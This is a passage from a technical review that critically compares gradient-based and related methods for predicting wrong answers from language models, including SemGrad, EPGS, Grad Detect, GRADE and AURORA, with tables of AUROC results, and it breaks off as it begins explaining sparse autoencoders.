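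One reply to this objection is that trained models don't have arbitrary scales. The usual penalty on large weights favours balanced pairs, since $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is smallest for a given product when the two weights are equal. In the eight public models that Kim examined, balancing the paired matrices required scaling factors only between 0.84 and 1.08. This makes the objection less serious for rankings within a single unmodified model. It is still serious for any threshold set on one model and used on another, and for compressed models, because several compression methods rescale neighbouring layers in this way.

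Kim tested two repairs. One balances each pair of matrices before measuring, and the other multiplies the gradient norm of each block of weights by the norm of those weights. With either repair, rescaling did not change which attention heads were chosen as most important in any of the 66 tests, although a score that is unaffected by rescaling may still not be useful. The gradient with respect to the input also avoids the problem, because it depends only on the function. Rescaling queries and keys doesn't affect the gradient with respect to the hidden state between layers either, because the change happens inside an attention head and doesn't alter the hidden state.

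## How well does the gradient norm predict wrong answers?

The squared gradient norm estimates how much plausible versions of a model disagree about an answer. If both disagreement and mistakes occur where the model lacks knowledge, wrong answers should have larger norms than right ones. Grünefeld and colleagues tested this on question answering and found that the norm alone predicted wrong answers little better than guessing.

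### Four models and two sets of questions

The questions came from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. TriviaQA tests factual recall, for example by asking for the title of the autobiography Michael Jackson wrote in 1988. TruthfulQA is built around misconceptions and asks, for example, what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The popular answer, that they grow in your stomach, is false. Acceptable answers range from "nothing happens" to "they pass through your digestive system".

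Four models answered the questions: Meta's Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, the Allen Institute's OLMo 1B and Microsoft's Phi-4. All four ran with their weights stored at low precision. Another language model judged an answer correct if it meant the same as a reference answer.

For each model and collection, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted correctness from an uncertainty score and measured its AUROC, repeating this over 300 random resamples. With a single score as input, the regression can only keep the score's order or reverse it. With two scores, it also learns how much weight to give each. These are the averages over the four models, with standard deviations:

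| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.08 |
| Entropy that ignores meaning | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.08 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.09 |
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.55 ± 0.07 |
| Norm and $p(1-p)$ together | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.08 |

P(True) was clearly the best predictor of wrong answers on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, the gradient norm combined with $p(1-p)$ did best, and its lead over P(True) and both entropies remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The norm alone was indistinguishable from P(True) and semantic entropy on TruthfulQA and significantly worse than both on TriviaQA.

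These tests probably overstate the significance of the differences. They compare AUROCs across ten random splits of the same answers, and the splits overlap, so the ten results aren't independent. The best-performing method on TruthfulQA also combines two signals, while the method it is compared with uses one. A regression on both P(True) and $p(1-p)$ would be a fairer comparison.

Semantic entropy scored only 0.55 and 0.54 here, compared with the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Something in the set-up, perhaps the compressed models or the way the answers were judged, seems to have made errors hard to detect by sampling as well as by the gradient norm. The norm's 0.52 on TriviaQA is therefore better compared with semantic entropy's 0.55 in the same experiment than with results from other studies.

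### What the gradient adds to $p(1-p)$

Most of the combined score's advantage over guessing comes from $p(1-p)$, which can be computed without a gradient. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On TriviaQA, $p(1-p)$ alone reaches 0.60 and the combined score reaches 0.61. On TruthfulQA, they reach 0.60 and 0.63. Grünefeld and colleagues estimate that adding the gradient norm raised the AUROC by 0.027 on TruthfulQA, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.054. On TriviaQA the gain was 0.006, and the interval included zero.

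The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | TriviaQA: norm | TriviaQA: $p(1-p)$ | TriviaQA: both | TruthfulQA: norm | TruthfulQA: $p(1-p)$ | TruthfulQA: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

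The gain on TruthfulQA came from OLMo and Phi-4. For both Llama models, adding the norm made the prediction slightly worse. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that training data explains the difference, because a model that has seen more relevant text has less epistemic uncertainty left to detect, so most of the predictive signal comes from $p(1-p)$. That is possible, but four models are limited evidence for it, and OLMo's scores of 0.53 and 0.51 are close to guessing.

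The norm's best result, 0.63, and its worst, 0.42, both come from Phi-4. The 0.42 is odd because the regression should have reversed a signal that consistently pointed the wrong way. One possible explanation is that the regression fits the size of the norms, while AUROC depends only on their order. A few very large norms could then determine the direction of the fit even if most answers followed the opposite trend.

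The norm's best score, 0.63 for Phi-4 on TruthfulQA, doesn't show that larger norms marked wrong answers, because the regression is fitted separately to each model and can link larger norms to either right or wrong answers. When Grünefeld and colleagues applied a regression fitted on the other three models to the same Phi-4 answers, it scored 0.37, which is 1 minus 0.63. They interpret this as larger norms going with correct answers, which would contradict the theory behind using the norm.

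Grünefeld and colleagues also compared the norm with P(True) and found a rank correlation of −0.23 on TruthfulQA and −0.21 on TriviaQA. Larger norms went with lower self-assessed confidence, but only weakly. They conclude that the norm captures information largely complementary to P(True). But a score that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly with P(True). To complement P(True), the norm has to predict errors that P(True) misses, and on TriviaQA it barely predicts errors at all. A regression that predicts errors from both scores would test the claim directly.

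### Do factual errors coincide with disagreement?

Grünefeld and colleagues argue that uncertainty and correctness are largely independent on TriviaQA, because a model can be as confident in a distorted fact it has memorised as in a true one. A model can make factual errors even when plausible settings of its weights agree, so they suggest that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for detecting hallucinations than earlier work assumed. They expect uncertainty to be more informative on TruthfulQA, where a popular answer competes with a true one.

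The claim about independence is too strong. P(True) scored 0.69 and $p(1-p)$ scored 0.60 on the same TriviaQA answers, so the models tended to be less sure when they were wrong. The narrower claim about disagreement is more plausible, since models that learned the same distortion would agree on it. How often models are confidently wrong seems to vary. Of the six models that Alansari and colleagues studied, some were wrong confidently more often than hesitantly, while others tended to have low confidence when they were wrong.

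But models also get trivia wrong by guessing at facts they have barely seen. Epistemic uncertainty is meant to measure this missing knowledge. A model as small as OLMo 1B should make many such errors on TriviaQA, yet its norm reached only 0.55. Either plausible versions of the model don't disagree much on these guesses, or the squared norm doesn't measure disagreement well in models of this size. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it has no independent measure of disagreement for a language model.

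The evidence from TruthfulQA is also weak. The gradient norm's average was only 0.03 higher there than on TriviaQA, and Phi-4 accounts for all of the difference. Without Phi-4, the averages are about 0.52 on TruthfulQA and 0.55 on TriviaQA. P(True) changed much more, falling from 0.69 on TriviaQA to 0.55 on TruthfulQA, but that has a simpler explanation. A model that has learned a myth will tend to endorse it when asked whether it is true.

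Two answers can also compete without plausible versions of the model disagreeing. If every version splits its probability between a myth and its correction in the same way, the uncertainty is aleatoric. This would fit the TruthfulQA results, where $p(1-p)$ outperformed the norm on average.

### Gradients with respect to the question's meaning

Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty*, take gradients with respect to hidden states instead of weights. Their method, SemGrad, is based on the intuition that a confident model should give nearly the same distribution of answers when someone rephrases the question. Rephrasing shifts the hidden states that encode the question slightly. The gradient is small if small shifts in those states barely change the output.

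The SemGrad paper describes its method as the first gradient-based one for free-form answers, but in *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong* (2024), Hu and colleagues had already trained a hallucination detector on embeddings and gradients together.

The argument against weight gradients is that even an ideal model has non-zero gradients on questions with several good answers. According to a summary of *SemGrad* (2026), this makes an open question look like ignorance. Stability under rephrasing doesn't depend on the number of valid answers, because an ideal model would divide its probability among them in the same way for every wording.

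This argument is incomplete because a gradient norm measures sensitivity in every direction, including directions that change the question's meaning. A model that answers questions about capitals correctly should change its answer when "France" becomes "Germany", so some sensitivity reflects knowledge. A stable answer can also be wrong, since a model can repeat a myth however the question is worded. A confident mistake should get a low SemGrad score, just as it gets a low weight-gradient score.

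### Finding the states that encode meaning

To decide which hidden states to use, Li and colleagues had a GPT model write several paraphrases of each question. For each layer and token position, they measured how similar the hidden states were across paraphrases of one question and across different questions. The Semantic Preservation Score is the first similarity minus the second. If paraphrases have a similarity of 0.9 and different questions 0.4, the score is 0.5. If both are 0.9, the score is zero, which means the hidden state barely depends on which question the model received.

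According to *SemGrad*, each model had one token position that scored well on every dataset. For Mistral-Nemo, it was the last token of the user's message. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, it was a formatting marker that opens a conversation turn. The marker has no meaning of its own, but attention lets its hidden state collect information from earlier tokens. The high scores were mostly in the deeper half of the layers, while the early layers mainly reflected the wording.

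SemGrad joins the hidden states at the chosen token, from just past the middle layer to the last but one, into one long vector $h$ with $d$ entries. It leaves out the final layer because later tokens don't attend to that layer's output. The score for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$S = \frac{1}{d}\,\Big\lVert \nabla_h \sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \Big\rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, and the subscript 1 means adding up absolute values. The weight $\omega_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at that token, which the method treats as a constant when differentiating. Tokens the model finds obvious, such as the second half of a familiar word, therefore count for little, and tokens where it hesitates count for more.

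For comparison, Li and colleagues built ParaGrad, which uses the same weighted sum as SemGrad but takes the gradient with respect to the model's final matrix. HybridGrad combines the two, weighting ParaGrad by $e^{-\bar\omega}$ and SemGrad by $1 - e^{-\bar\omega}$, where $\bar\omega$ is the average token entropy. ParaGrad's weight is about 90% at an average entropy of 0.1 and about 37% at 1.

### Results and ablations

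Li and colleagues tested three models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Their table of AUROCs, averaged over the models, includes ExGrad, the weight-gradient score designed for image classifiers, and SAR, which samples several answers and was the strongest earlier method:

| Method | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 0.749 | 0.841 | 0.670 | 0.753 |
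| ExGrad | 0.743 | 0.834 | 0.641 | 0.739 |
| ParaGrad | 0.750 | 0.848 | 0.670 | 0.756 |
| SemGrad | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.703 | 0.758 |
| HybridGrad | 0.754 | 0.839 | 0.705 | 0.766 |

Whether gradients work better when taken with respect to hidden states (SemGrad) or weights (ParaGrad) depends on the questions. In the direct comparison, SemGrad scored 0.033 higher than ParaGrad on TruthfulQA, where many questions have several acceptable answers, but 0.023 lower on TriviaQA and 0.005 lower on SciQ. This matches the prediction from the argument about open questions.

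The lead on TruthfulQA is modest for a set of 817 questions. If about half the answers are wrong, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The lead is probably still real, because comparing two methods on the same answers is more precise than this error suggests, and the lead is an average over three models.

The ablations in *SemGrad* give less support for choosing the token carefully. With Llama on TruthfulQA, the full method scored 0.694. It scored 0.691 with the last input token instead of the selected one, and 0.681 with a single late layer instead of the whole deeper half. Hidden states with low preservation scores did much worse, so the choice of hidden state does matter, but a simple rule such as "last token, deeper layers" seems to give nearly all of the benefit.

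Removing SemGrad's entropy weights lowered its score only slightly on TruthfulQA, to 0.690, but by 0.034 on TriviaQA. The entropies come from the forward pass, so on factual recall a noticeable part of SemGrad's performance comes from an ordinary output signal. Average token entropy alone would be the natural baseline for measuring what the gradient adds.

### Why the results differ so much

On TriviaQA, ParaGrad scored 0.85 and the squared gradient norm of Grünefeld and colleagues scored 0.52. Both use gradients with respect to the weights, so the choice between weights and hidden states can't explain the gap.

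The different models and ways of judging answers probably explain part of the gap between the gradient scores. On TriviaQA, the sampling baseline SAR scored 0.84 in one experiment and semantic entropy scored 0.55 in the other. These are different methods, but the gap between them is nearly as large. ParaGrad scored 0.007 above the baseline in its experiment, and the squared norm scored 0.03 below the baseline in its experiment.

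The quantity being differentiated may explain some of the rest. Grünefeld and colleagues differentiate the probability of a token, while Li and colleagues differentiate its logarithm, and the two gradients are related by

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

The extra factor of $p$ shrinks the gradient when the model gives its own answer a low probability. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over twenty names in the first case, and gives one name 0.95 and a single alternative 0.05 in the second. If the final hidden state has length 1, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the final matrix has a norm of about 0.97 in the first case and 0.07 in the second, so the unsure answer gets a much higher uncertainty score. The gradient of the probability has norms of about 0.049 and 0.067, so the confident answer gets a slightly higher uncertainty score than the unsure one.

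In longer answers, the same factor gives less weight to the tokens the model found improbable, which are often the names and dates that determine whether an answer is right. SemGrad and ParaGrad do nearly the opposite, because their entropy weights emphasise tokens where the model was uncertain. But the factor can't be the whole explanation. In the example with twenty names, $p(1-p)$ also doesn't distinguish the unsure answer from the confident one, yet it scored 0.60 on TriviaQA while the norm scored 0.52. Differentiating both quantities in the same models, on the same answers, would show how much the choice of quantity matters.

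How well each method works depends on the type of question. In the tests by Li and colleagues, all five methods in the table did worst on TruthfulQA. Gradients also helped most there, with HybridGrad scoring 0.035 higher than SAR. On TriviaQA, HybridGrad scored 0.002 lower than SAR.

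## Do a gradient's direction and stability say more than its size?

When a model is nearly certain of an answer, the gradient is usually small whether the answer is right or wrong, because the loss is already close to zero. This weakens any signal based on the gradient norm, since output probabilities also miss confident errors. But a small gradient still has a direction, which may stay stable or change when the input is perturbed. Several methods from 2026 predict errors from the gradient's direction, stability or internal structure, and some also use its norm.

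### Flat facts and sharp errors

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose that facts and confident errors differ in the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. For example, the loss $\tfrac12 a w^2$, with a single weight $w$, has curvature $a$. Its gradient at $w=0$ is zero for any $a$. If the weight moves to 0.01, the gradient becomes 0.01 when $a$ is 1, but 1 when $a$ is 100.

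On this hypothesis, a well-known fact appears in many contexts, so the model learns several redundant features that support it. A small change to the weights should then raise the loss only slightly, which means the loss around that answer would be flat. A confident error would come from memorising a sparse or noisy pattern, and the loss around it would be sharp. Because the model has only one set of weights, "flat" and "sharp" have to describe the loss for one answer at those weights.

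Measuring curvature directly takes a lot of computation, so Liew and colleagues built a substitute called EPGS (embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity). Suppose a model is asked who directed *Inception* and replies with a sentence naming Christopher Nolan. A second, small model picks out the name, and EPGS computes the loss on those tokens alone, ignoring the filler words around them. One backward pass gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights of the last transformer block. EPGS then adds random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the question's tokens before the first layer, and computes the gradient again for the same answer. The score is

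$$S = \lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert\,\big(1-\cos(g_{\text{clean}}, g_{\text{noisy}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the clean gradient is (3, 4) and the noisy one is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 5 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.2. If the noisy gradient is (−4, 3), the cosine is 0 and the score is 5.

In one published example, Llama-3-8B was wrong to name Oracle as the world's first teletext service instead of Ceefax, and its answer scored 87. Its correct answer that the troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere scored 20.

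### What the theorem covers

Liew and colleagues support the score with a theorem. They treat the noise as equivalent to a small change $\nu$ in the last block's weights and show that, approximately,

$$\lVert g_{\text{noisy}}\rVert \le \lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\nu\rVert$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the sharpest direction. The proof assumes that the clean gradient is zero. But the score multiplies by the length of the clean gradient, so under that assumption every answer would score zero.

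The theorem also limits the length of the noisy gradient, but the score doesn't depend on that length. If the noise changed the gradient from (3, 4) to (30, 40), its length would grow tenfold, which is the kind of spike the theory links to a sharp error, yet the cosine would still be 1 and the score 0.

Liew and colleagues connect length with direction by arguing that a large random change to a gradient will probably be perpendicular to it, because almost any two random directions are perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. But the change that curvature produces isn't random. In logistic regression, the gradient always points along the input vector, so moving the weights can lengthen or shorten it but can't turn it, however sharp the loss is. A transformer block's gradients can turn, but how far they turn is a separate question from how sharp the loss is.

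An upper bound doesn't show that sharp regions produce spikes, even in the noisy gradient's length. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0 in another. Then $\lambda_{\max}$ is 100, but a shift along the second direction doesn't change the gradient.

### Measured curvature

The more persuasive evidence comes from measuring the curvature directly. Liew and colleagues computed $\lambda_{\max}$ for 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to TriviaQA questions, all of which Llama-3-8B had given with a probability above 80%. The EPGS score correlated with the measured curvature at 0.855, and the curvature was on average 2.5 times as large for the incorrect answers.

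A difference in confidence could produce both results. In logistic regression with an input of length 1, the gradient of the loss for the predicted class has norm $1-p$, and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. At a probability of 0.8 these are 0.2 and 0.16, and at 0.99 they are both about 0.01. Above 0.8 the two rise and fall together, with no memorisation involved. In this simple model, probabilities of 0.97 for the facts and 0.92 for the errors are enough to produce a ratio of 2.5.

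Gradient size and curvature are linked beyond this example. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard identity for models trained to predict the next token. The average squared gradient equals the average curvature if answers are sampled from the model's own distribution. A score that includes the gradient's norm should therefore correlate with curvature even if its directional part contributes nothing. Comparing facts and errors of equal probability would show whether their curvature differs for reasons other than probability.

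Merullo and colleagues also tested which abilities depend on narrowly used weights. They estimated the curvature of weight matrices in the Allen Institute's OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. A single memorised passage has high curvature in a few directions, but those directions differ from passage to passage, so on average they look flat. The researchers removed the flattest directions from three late layers and measured how much of its original accuracy the model kept:

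| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Recalling true facts therefore depends partly on the same kind of weights as reciting memorised text, especially for rare facts. Accuracy on the rarest type, such as naming a company's chief executive, fell by 78%, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city barely changed. This fits part of the flat-and-sharp hypothesis, because common facts seem to have broader support. But it suggests a division between common and rare statements, not between true and false ones, and Liew and colleagues accept that EPGS may flag rare facts.

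If the hypothesis is right, a popular myth should look flat, because the training text repeats it in many contexts. On TruthfulQA, which consists of such myths, EPGS reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.70 on three models, which is better than guessing and better than the hypothesis would suggest. Asking the model whether its own answer was false did about as well on two of the three, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.65, so the models may not have been fully confident in the myths.

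Arithmetic doesn't fit the hypothesis well either. In the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, arithmetic depended on narrow directions more than any other ability except recitation, so under the hypothesis correct arithmetic should look sharp and be hard to tell from errors. But EPGS got its highest AUROCs on arithmetic word problems, from 0.89 to 0.97. These results are in tension with the hypothesis but don't refute it, because the two experiments used different models and layers. Liew and colleagues attribute the high scores to hesitant errors, whose gradients are large and unstable.

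### Results on repeated errors

Across three models and four collections of questions, EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations when the researchers tested all answers. For the harder test, they sampled five answers per question and kept only questions where the samples largely agreed in meaning. These are the AUROCs on that subset, with the best of six earlier methods chosen separately for each row:

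| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Best earlier method | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and Natural Questions consists of real Google searches. EPGS's two large leads over the best earlier method are on SQuAD. On the other two collections, its lead is 0.03 or less.

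Semantic entropy stays well above 0.5 in most rows, which is surprising for a set meant to exclude disagreement. In the stricter test by Tan and colleagues, it did no better than guessing on repeated errors. Five samples and a looser filter probably let some uncertain answers into the subset, so it doesn't test only confident errors.

The SQuAD result also depends on how Liew and colleagues decided which answers were wrong. The figures above use BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer's embeddings are to those of the reference. When they counted shared words instead, EPGS was best in only 6 of the 12 combinations on all answers. For Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, EPGS fell from 0.77 to 0.72, while semantic entropy rose from 0.67 to 0.75.

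They blame the word count for rejecting valid paraphrases. It surely rejects some, but randomly mislabelled answers should pull every method's score towards 0.5, and semantic entropy's score improved. Neither way of labelling checks the facts, and the references themselves can be poor. For example, one published "stubborn hallucination" is the answer "GED" to a question about the certificate people earn after finishing high school. The reference answer is "elementary school education certificate".

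### How small is the noise?

The theory concerns small disturbances, and the conference's lay summary of *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* describes "a tiny amount of artificial noise". At the default setting, however, the noise is 8 to 47 times as long as the embeddings it disturbs, depending on the model. Hardly anything of the question can remain, so the second gradient is closer to the gradient of the same answer to a garbled question than to the gradient at a nearby point on the same loss surface.

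Liew and colleagues interpret the method's success under such strong noise as evidence that sharpness is a large-scale property of the loss. They write that AUROC varies by less than 2% between noise settings from 0.001 to 1. Their own results for Llama-2-7B vary more:

| Noise setting | Noise length ÷ embedding length | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
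| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 (default) | 8.5 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 1 | about 85 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

On SQuAD, the AUROC ranges from 0.69 to 0.80 across noise settings, a spread about as wide as the method's largest leads over its competitors. The AUROC falls as the noise grows, then peaks at the largest setting, where the small-noise argument is weakest. Results for Llama-3-8B are steadier, varying by 0.02 to 0.03.

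Other disturbances work about as well as noise. The researchers tried adding a sentence such as "I just drank a coffee." to the prompt and randomly switching off parts of the network. With Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, these variants scored between 0.80 and 0.81. Paraphrasing the question, which best preserves its meaning, scored lower, at 0.76.

In this comparison, the figures for the prompt "Please answer this:" match those for EPGS to four decimal places in all six tests. Results from two different disturbances are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one set is probably a copying error.

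### Which factor does the work?

EPGS multiplies the gradient's norm by a measure of how much its direction changes under a disturbance, and either factor could account for most of the method's success. If noise turns nearly every gradient by about a right angle, the direction factor is close to 1 for every answer, and EPGS ranks answers by gradient norm. That would explain why the kind of disturbance matters so little. The poorer result with paraphrases suggests that the direction factor isn't always constant.

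Liew and colleagues varied the noise, the layer, the choice of entity and the sampling temperature, but they report no test of the norm or the cosine term alone. ParaGrad, Li and colleagues' weight-gradient score, averaged 0.85 on TriviaQA using only the gradient's norm. This shows that a norm can reach this level without noise, but it doesn't prove that EPGS needs none, because the two studies used different models and labels.

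Part of the advantage could also come from using only the entity tokens, since none of the earlier methods in the comparison uses the probability of those tokens alone. This restriction helps a good deal in some cases but doesn't account for the whole advantage. Without it, the AUROC on all answers dropped from 0.70 to 0.61 for Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, but only from 0.77 to 0.76 for Llama-3-8B on SQuAD.

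One result suggests that EPGS measures more than confidence in the name. For Llama-2-7B, taking the gradient at the last block gave AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.89, but taking it at the model's final matrix, where its length depends mainly on the output probabilities, gave only 0.49 to 0.64. Liew and colleagues say that saturated probabilities mask the signal at the final matrix. But the last block's gradient comes from the same output error, passed one step further back, so saturation should shrink it too. Something in the last block seems to help, perhaps curvature or perhaps the hidden states that enter the gradient there.

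### Gradients of a reply the model never gave

In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) discard the gradient's length. They compute gradients for two fixed replies, "Sure" and "Unfortunately", instead of the model's own answer. They place each reply separately after the question, compute its loss, and take the gradient with respect to the weight matrix in each layer that returns the feed-forward block's result to the hidden state.

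They take questions with known outcomes and compute separate average gradients for those the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer. At each layer, they compute the cosine between a new question's gradient and each average. If the new gradient is (3, 4), and the averages for correct and incorrect answers point along (0, 1) and (1, 0), the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6. A gradient of (30, 40) would give the same cosines because it has the same direction. A small transformer trained on these cosines then makes the prediction.

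Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets. AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 for telling correct from incorrect answers, and from 0.97 to 0.99 for predicting whether the model would decline to answer.

Grad Detect computes its gradients without the generated answer, so it can predict whether the model will get a question wrong but can't judge a particular answer. If the model says "Paris" in one sample and "London" in another, both get the same score, so the method can't help choose between them. It is suitable for deciding in advance whether to look something up.

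The near-perfect prediction of refusals may not require gradients. A model that is about to decline should give a high probability to an opening such as "Unfortunately", and the gradient of that word's loss depends on that probability, which a forward pass gives directly. Kamat and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones only for predicting correctness, so they didn't test whether simpler methods predict refusals as well.

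They also report that the last five layers "concentrate over 97% of the discriminative gradient signal". This figure is based on a classifier that sees only those layers and keeps 98–99% of its full accuracy. But the first five layers alone keep 96–97%, so the signal can't be concentrated at the end. These percentages also overstate how much each group keeps, because the classes are the same size and guessing gives 50% accuracy. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 76.8% with all layers, 75.7% with the last five and 74.6% with the first five. The last five therefore keep 96% of the gain over guessing, and the first five keep 92%.

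Backpropagation carries the output error through all the later layers before it reaches the first five, so their gradients contain information from the whole network. A failure signal in these gradients therefore doesn't mean that the early layers alone can indicate whether the model will fail.

The results are also unusually regular. For each of the eleven models, accuracy was 0.3 or 0.4 points lower on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, although most methods do much worse on TruthfulQA. Even with all 817 TruthfulQA questions, an accuracy near 75% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so differences this consistent are hard to explain as chance. A replication would be valuable before anyone relies on the exact figures.

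### What a direction contains

A gradient's direction isn't independent of the hidden states. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, write out the gradient for the same feed-forward matrix and show that each of its rows is a weighted sum of the hidden states entering that matrix, with weights that come from the backpropagated errors. For gradients from a single token, the cosine splits into two factors:

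$$\cos(\delta h^\top, \delta' h'^\top) = \cos(\delta,\delta')\cos(h,h')$$

If the errors have a cosine of 0.9 and the hidden states a cosine of 0.8, the gradients have a cosine of 0.72. Two questions on the same subject tend to have similar hidden states and therefore similar gradients, so a classifier could predict failure by recognising subjects the model is bad at. The natural baseline for a directional method is therefore a probe on the same hidden states.

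GRADE measures how many directions a gradient spreads over, which also doesn't depend on the gradient's length. A matrix's singular values measure its strength in each of a set of perpendicular directions. One version of GRADE divides their sum by the largest, so the values 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 2, while four equal values give 4. Multiplying the gradient by ten doesn't change these results. GRADE divides this count by the corresponding count for the hidden states and gives the ratios from all layers to a trained probe.

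A version that uses only the question, with no generated answer, had the best result in 19 of 36 comparisons across three models and six collections. This shows that the ratio helps predict errors. Wang and colleagues interpret the ratio as the share of the model's active knowledge that would need updating, but this interpretation needs separate evidence.

### How an update would turn the weights

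*AURORA* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) compares a gradient with the weights it would change. It attaches LoRA adapters, small low-rank matrices used to fine-tune a model with little compute, and computes the gradient of the loss for a question with its answer. It then calculates what each weight matrix would become after one training step, and takes two kinds of measurement from the old and new matrices.

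One is skewness, which describes how lopsided a set of values is. Here the values are the cosines between each row or column of the old matrix and the same row or column of the new one. If three rows don't turn and a fourth turns slightly, with cosines of 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, the skewness is about −1.15. A strongly negative value means that the update turns a few rows far more than the rest. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern positive skew, but the difference doesn't affect a classifier that learns the sign from examples.

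The other measurement is the rotation ratio. Any matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular axes, called its singular directions. An update may change only the amount of stretching, or it may also mix these axes. The rotation ratio is the share of the updated matrix that comes from this mixing. A 16-layer classifier receives both measurements for many of the model's matrices.

The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on right and wrong answers) was between 0.85 and 0.99 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, but often lower when it was tested on a different one. With Llama-3-8B, a classifier trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, scored 0.97 on TriviaQA but 0.56 on HaluEval, a dataset of correct and hallucinated answers. All three datasets test factual question answering, so the gap between the two scores may come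 from how the wrong answers were produced.

Unlike Grad Detect, AURORA computes its gradients from the answer being checked, but its high accuracy on HaluEval is weak evidence that it can detect a model's own confident errors. HaluEval supplies the answers, so the tested model didn't write them. The model may assign a low probability to a wrong answer from elsewhere, which produces a high loss and a large gradient. Such an answer is much easier to detect than a mistake the model is confident about.

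### Separating size from direction

AURORA's two measurements, skewness and the rotation ratio, respond differently to the length of the gradient. For a small update, doubling the gradient roughly quadruples how far each row's cosine falls below 1. The skewness of the cosines hardly changes, because it depends only on the shape of their distribution. The rotation ratio roughly doubles, because the mixing grows in proportion to the update while the original matrix stays the same size. A long gradient can therefore produce a high rotation ratio without pointing in an unusual direction.

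Zhang and colleagues tested the measurements separately on Google's Gemma 3 12B, training on HaluEval. Column skewness alone reached an accuracy of 0.976 on HaluEval and averaged 0.867 over all four collections. The rotation ratio alone reached 0.975 and 0.846, and all the measurements together reached 0.981 and 0.891. A measurement that nearly ignores length did as well as one that includes it, which is good evidence that the shape of an update contains information about wrong answers, at least ready-made ones. Grad Detect supports the same conclusion for questions that a model will get wrong.

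These results don't show that the gradient's norm is useless. Grad Detect, GRADE and AURORA all train a classifier on measurements from many layers, while Grünefeld and colleagues tested a single norm for the whole model, which performed poorly. Labelled training data and layer-by-layer detail could account for much of the difference. A fair test would give the same classifier the gradient norm at every layer, then the cosines, then both, on the same answers. Kamat and colleagues leave the norm out because it varies with text length and vocabulary, but they don't report how well it predicts errors. They already had the norms for such a test, since calculating a cosine involves dividing by the gradient's norm.

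## What does a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error measure?

The gradient methods need only the language model. Reconstruction error also needs a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the model's hidden states, but it requires no backward pass and no answer to check.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers build SAEs mainly to make hidden states readable. Individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean much, but the whole vector may be close to a sum of a few directions, each standing for something recognisable, such as French text or the name of a city. Researchers train an SAE to try to find those directions without labels.

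The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a list of latents $z$. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction and adds up the results:

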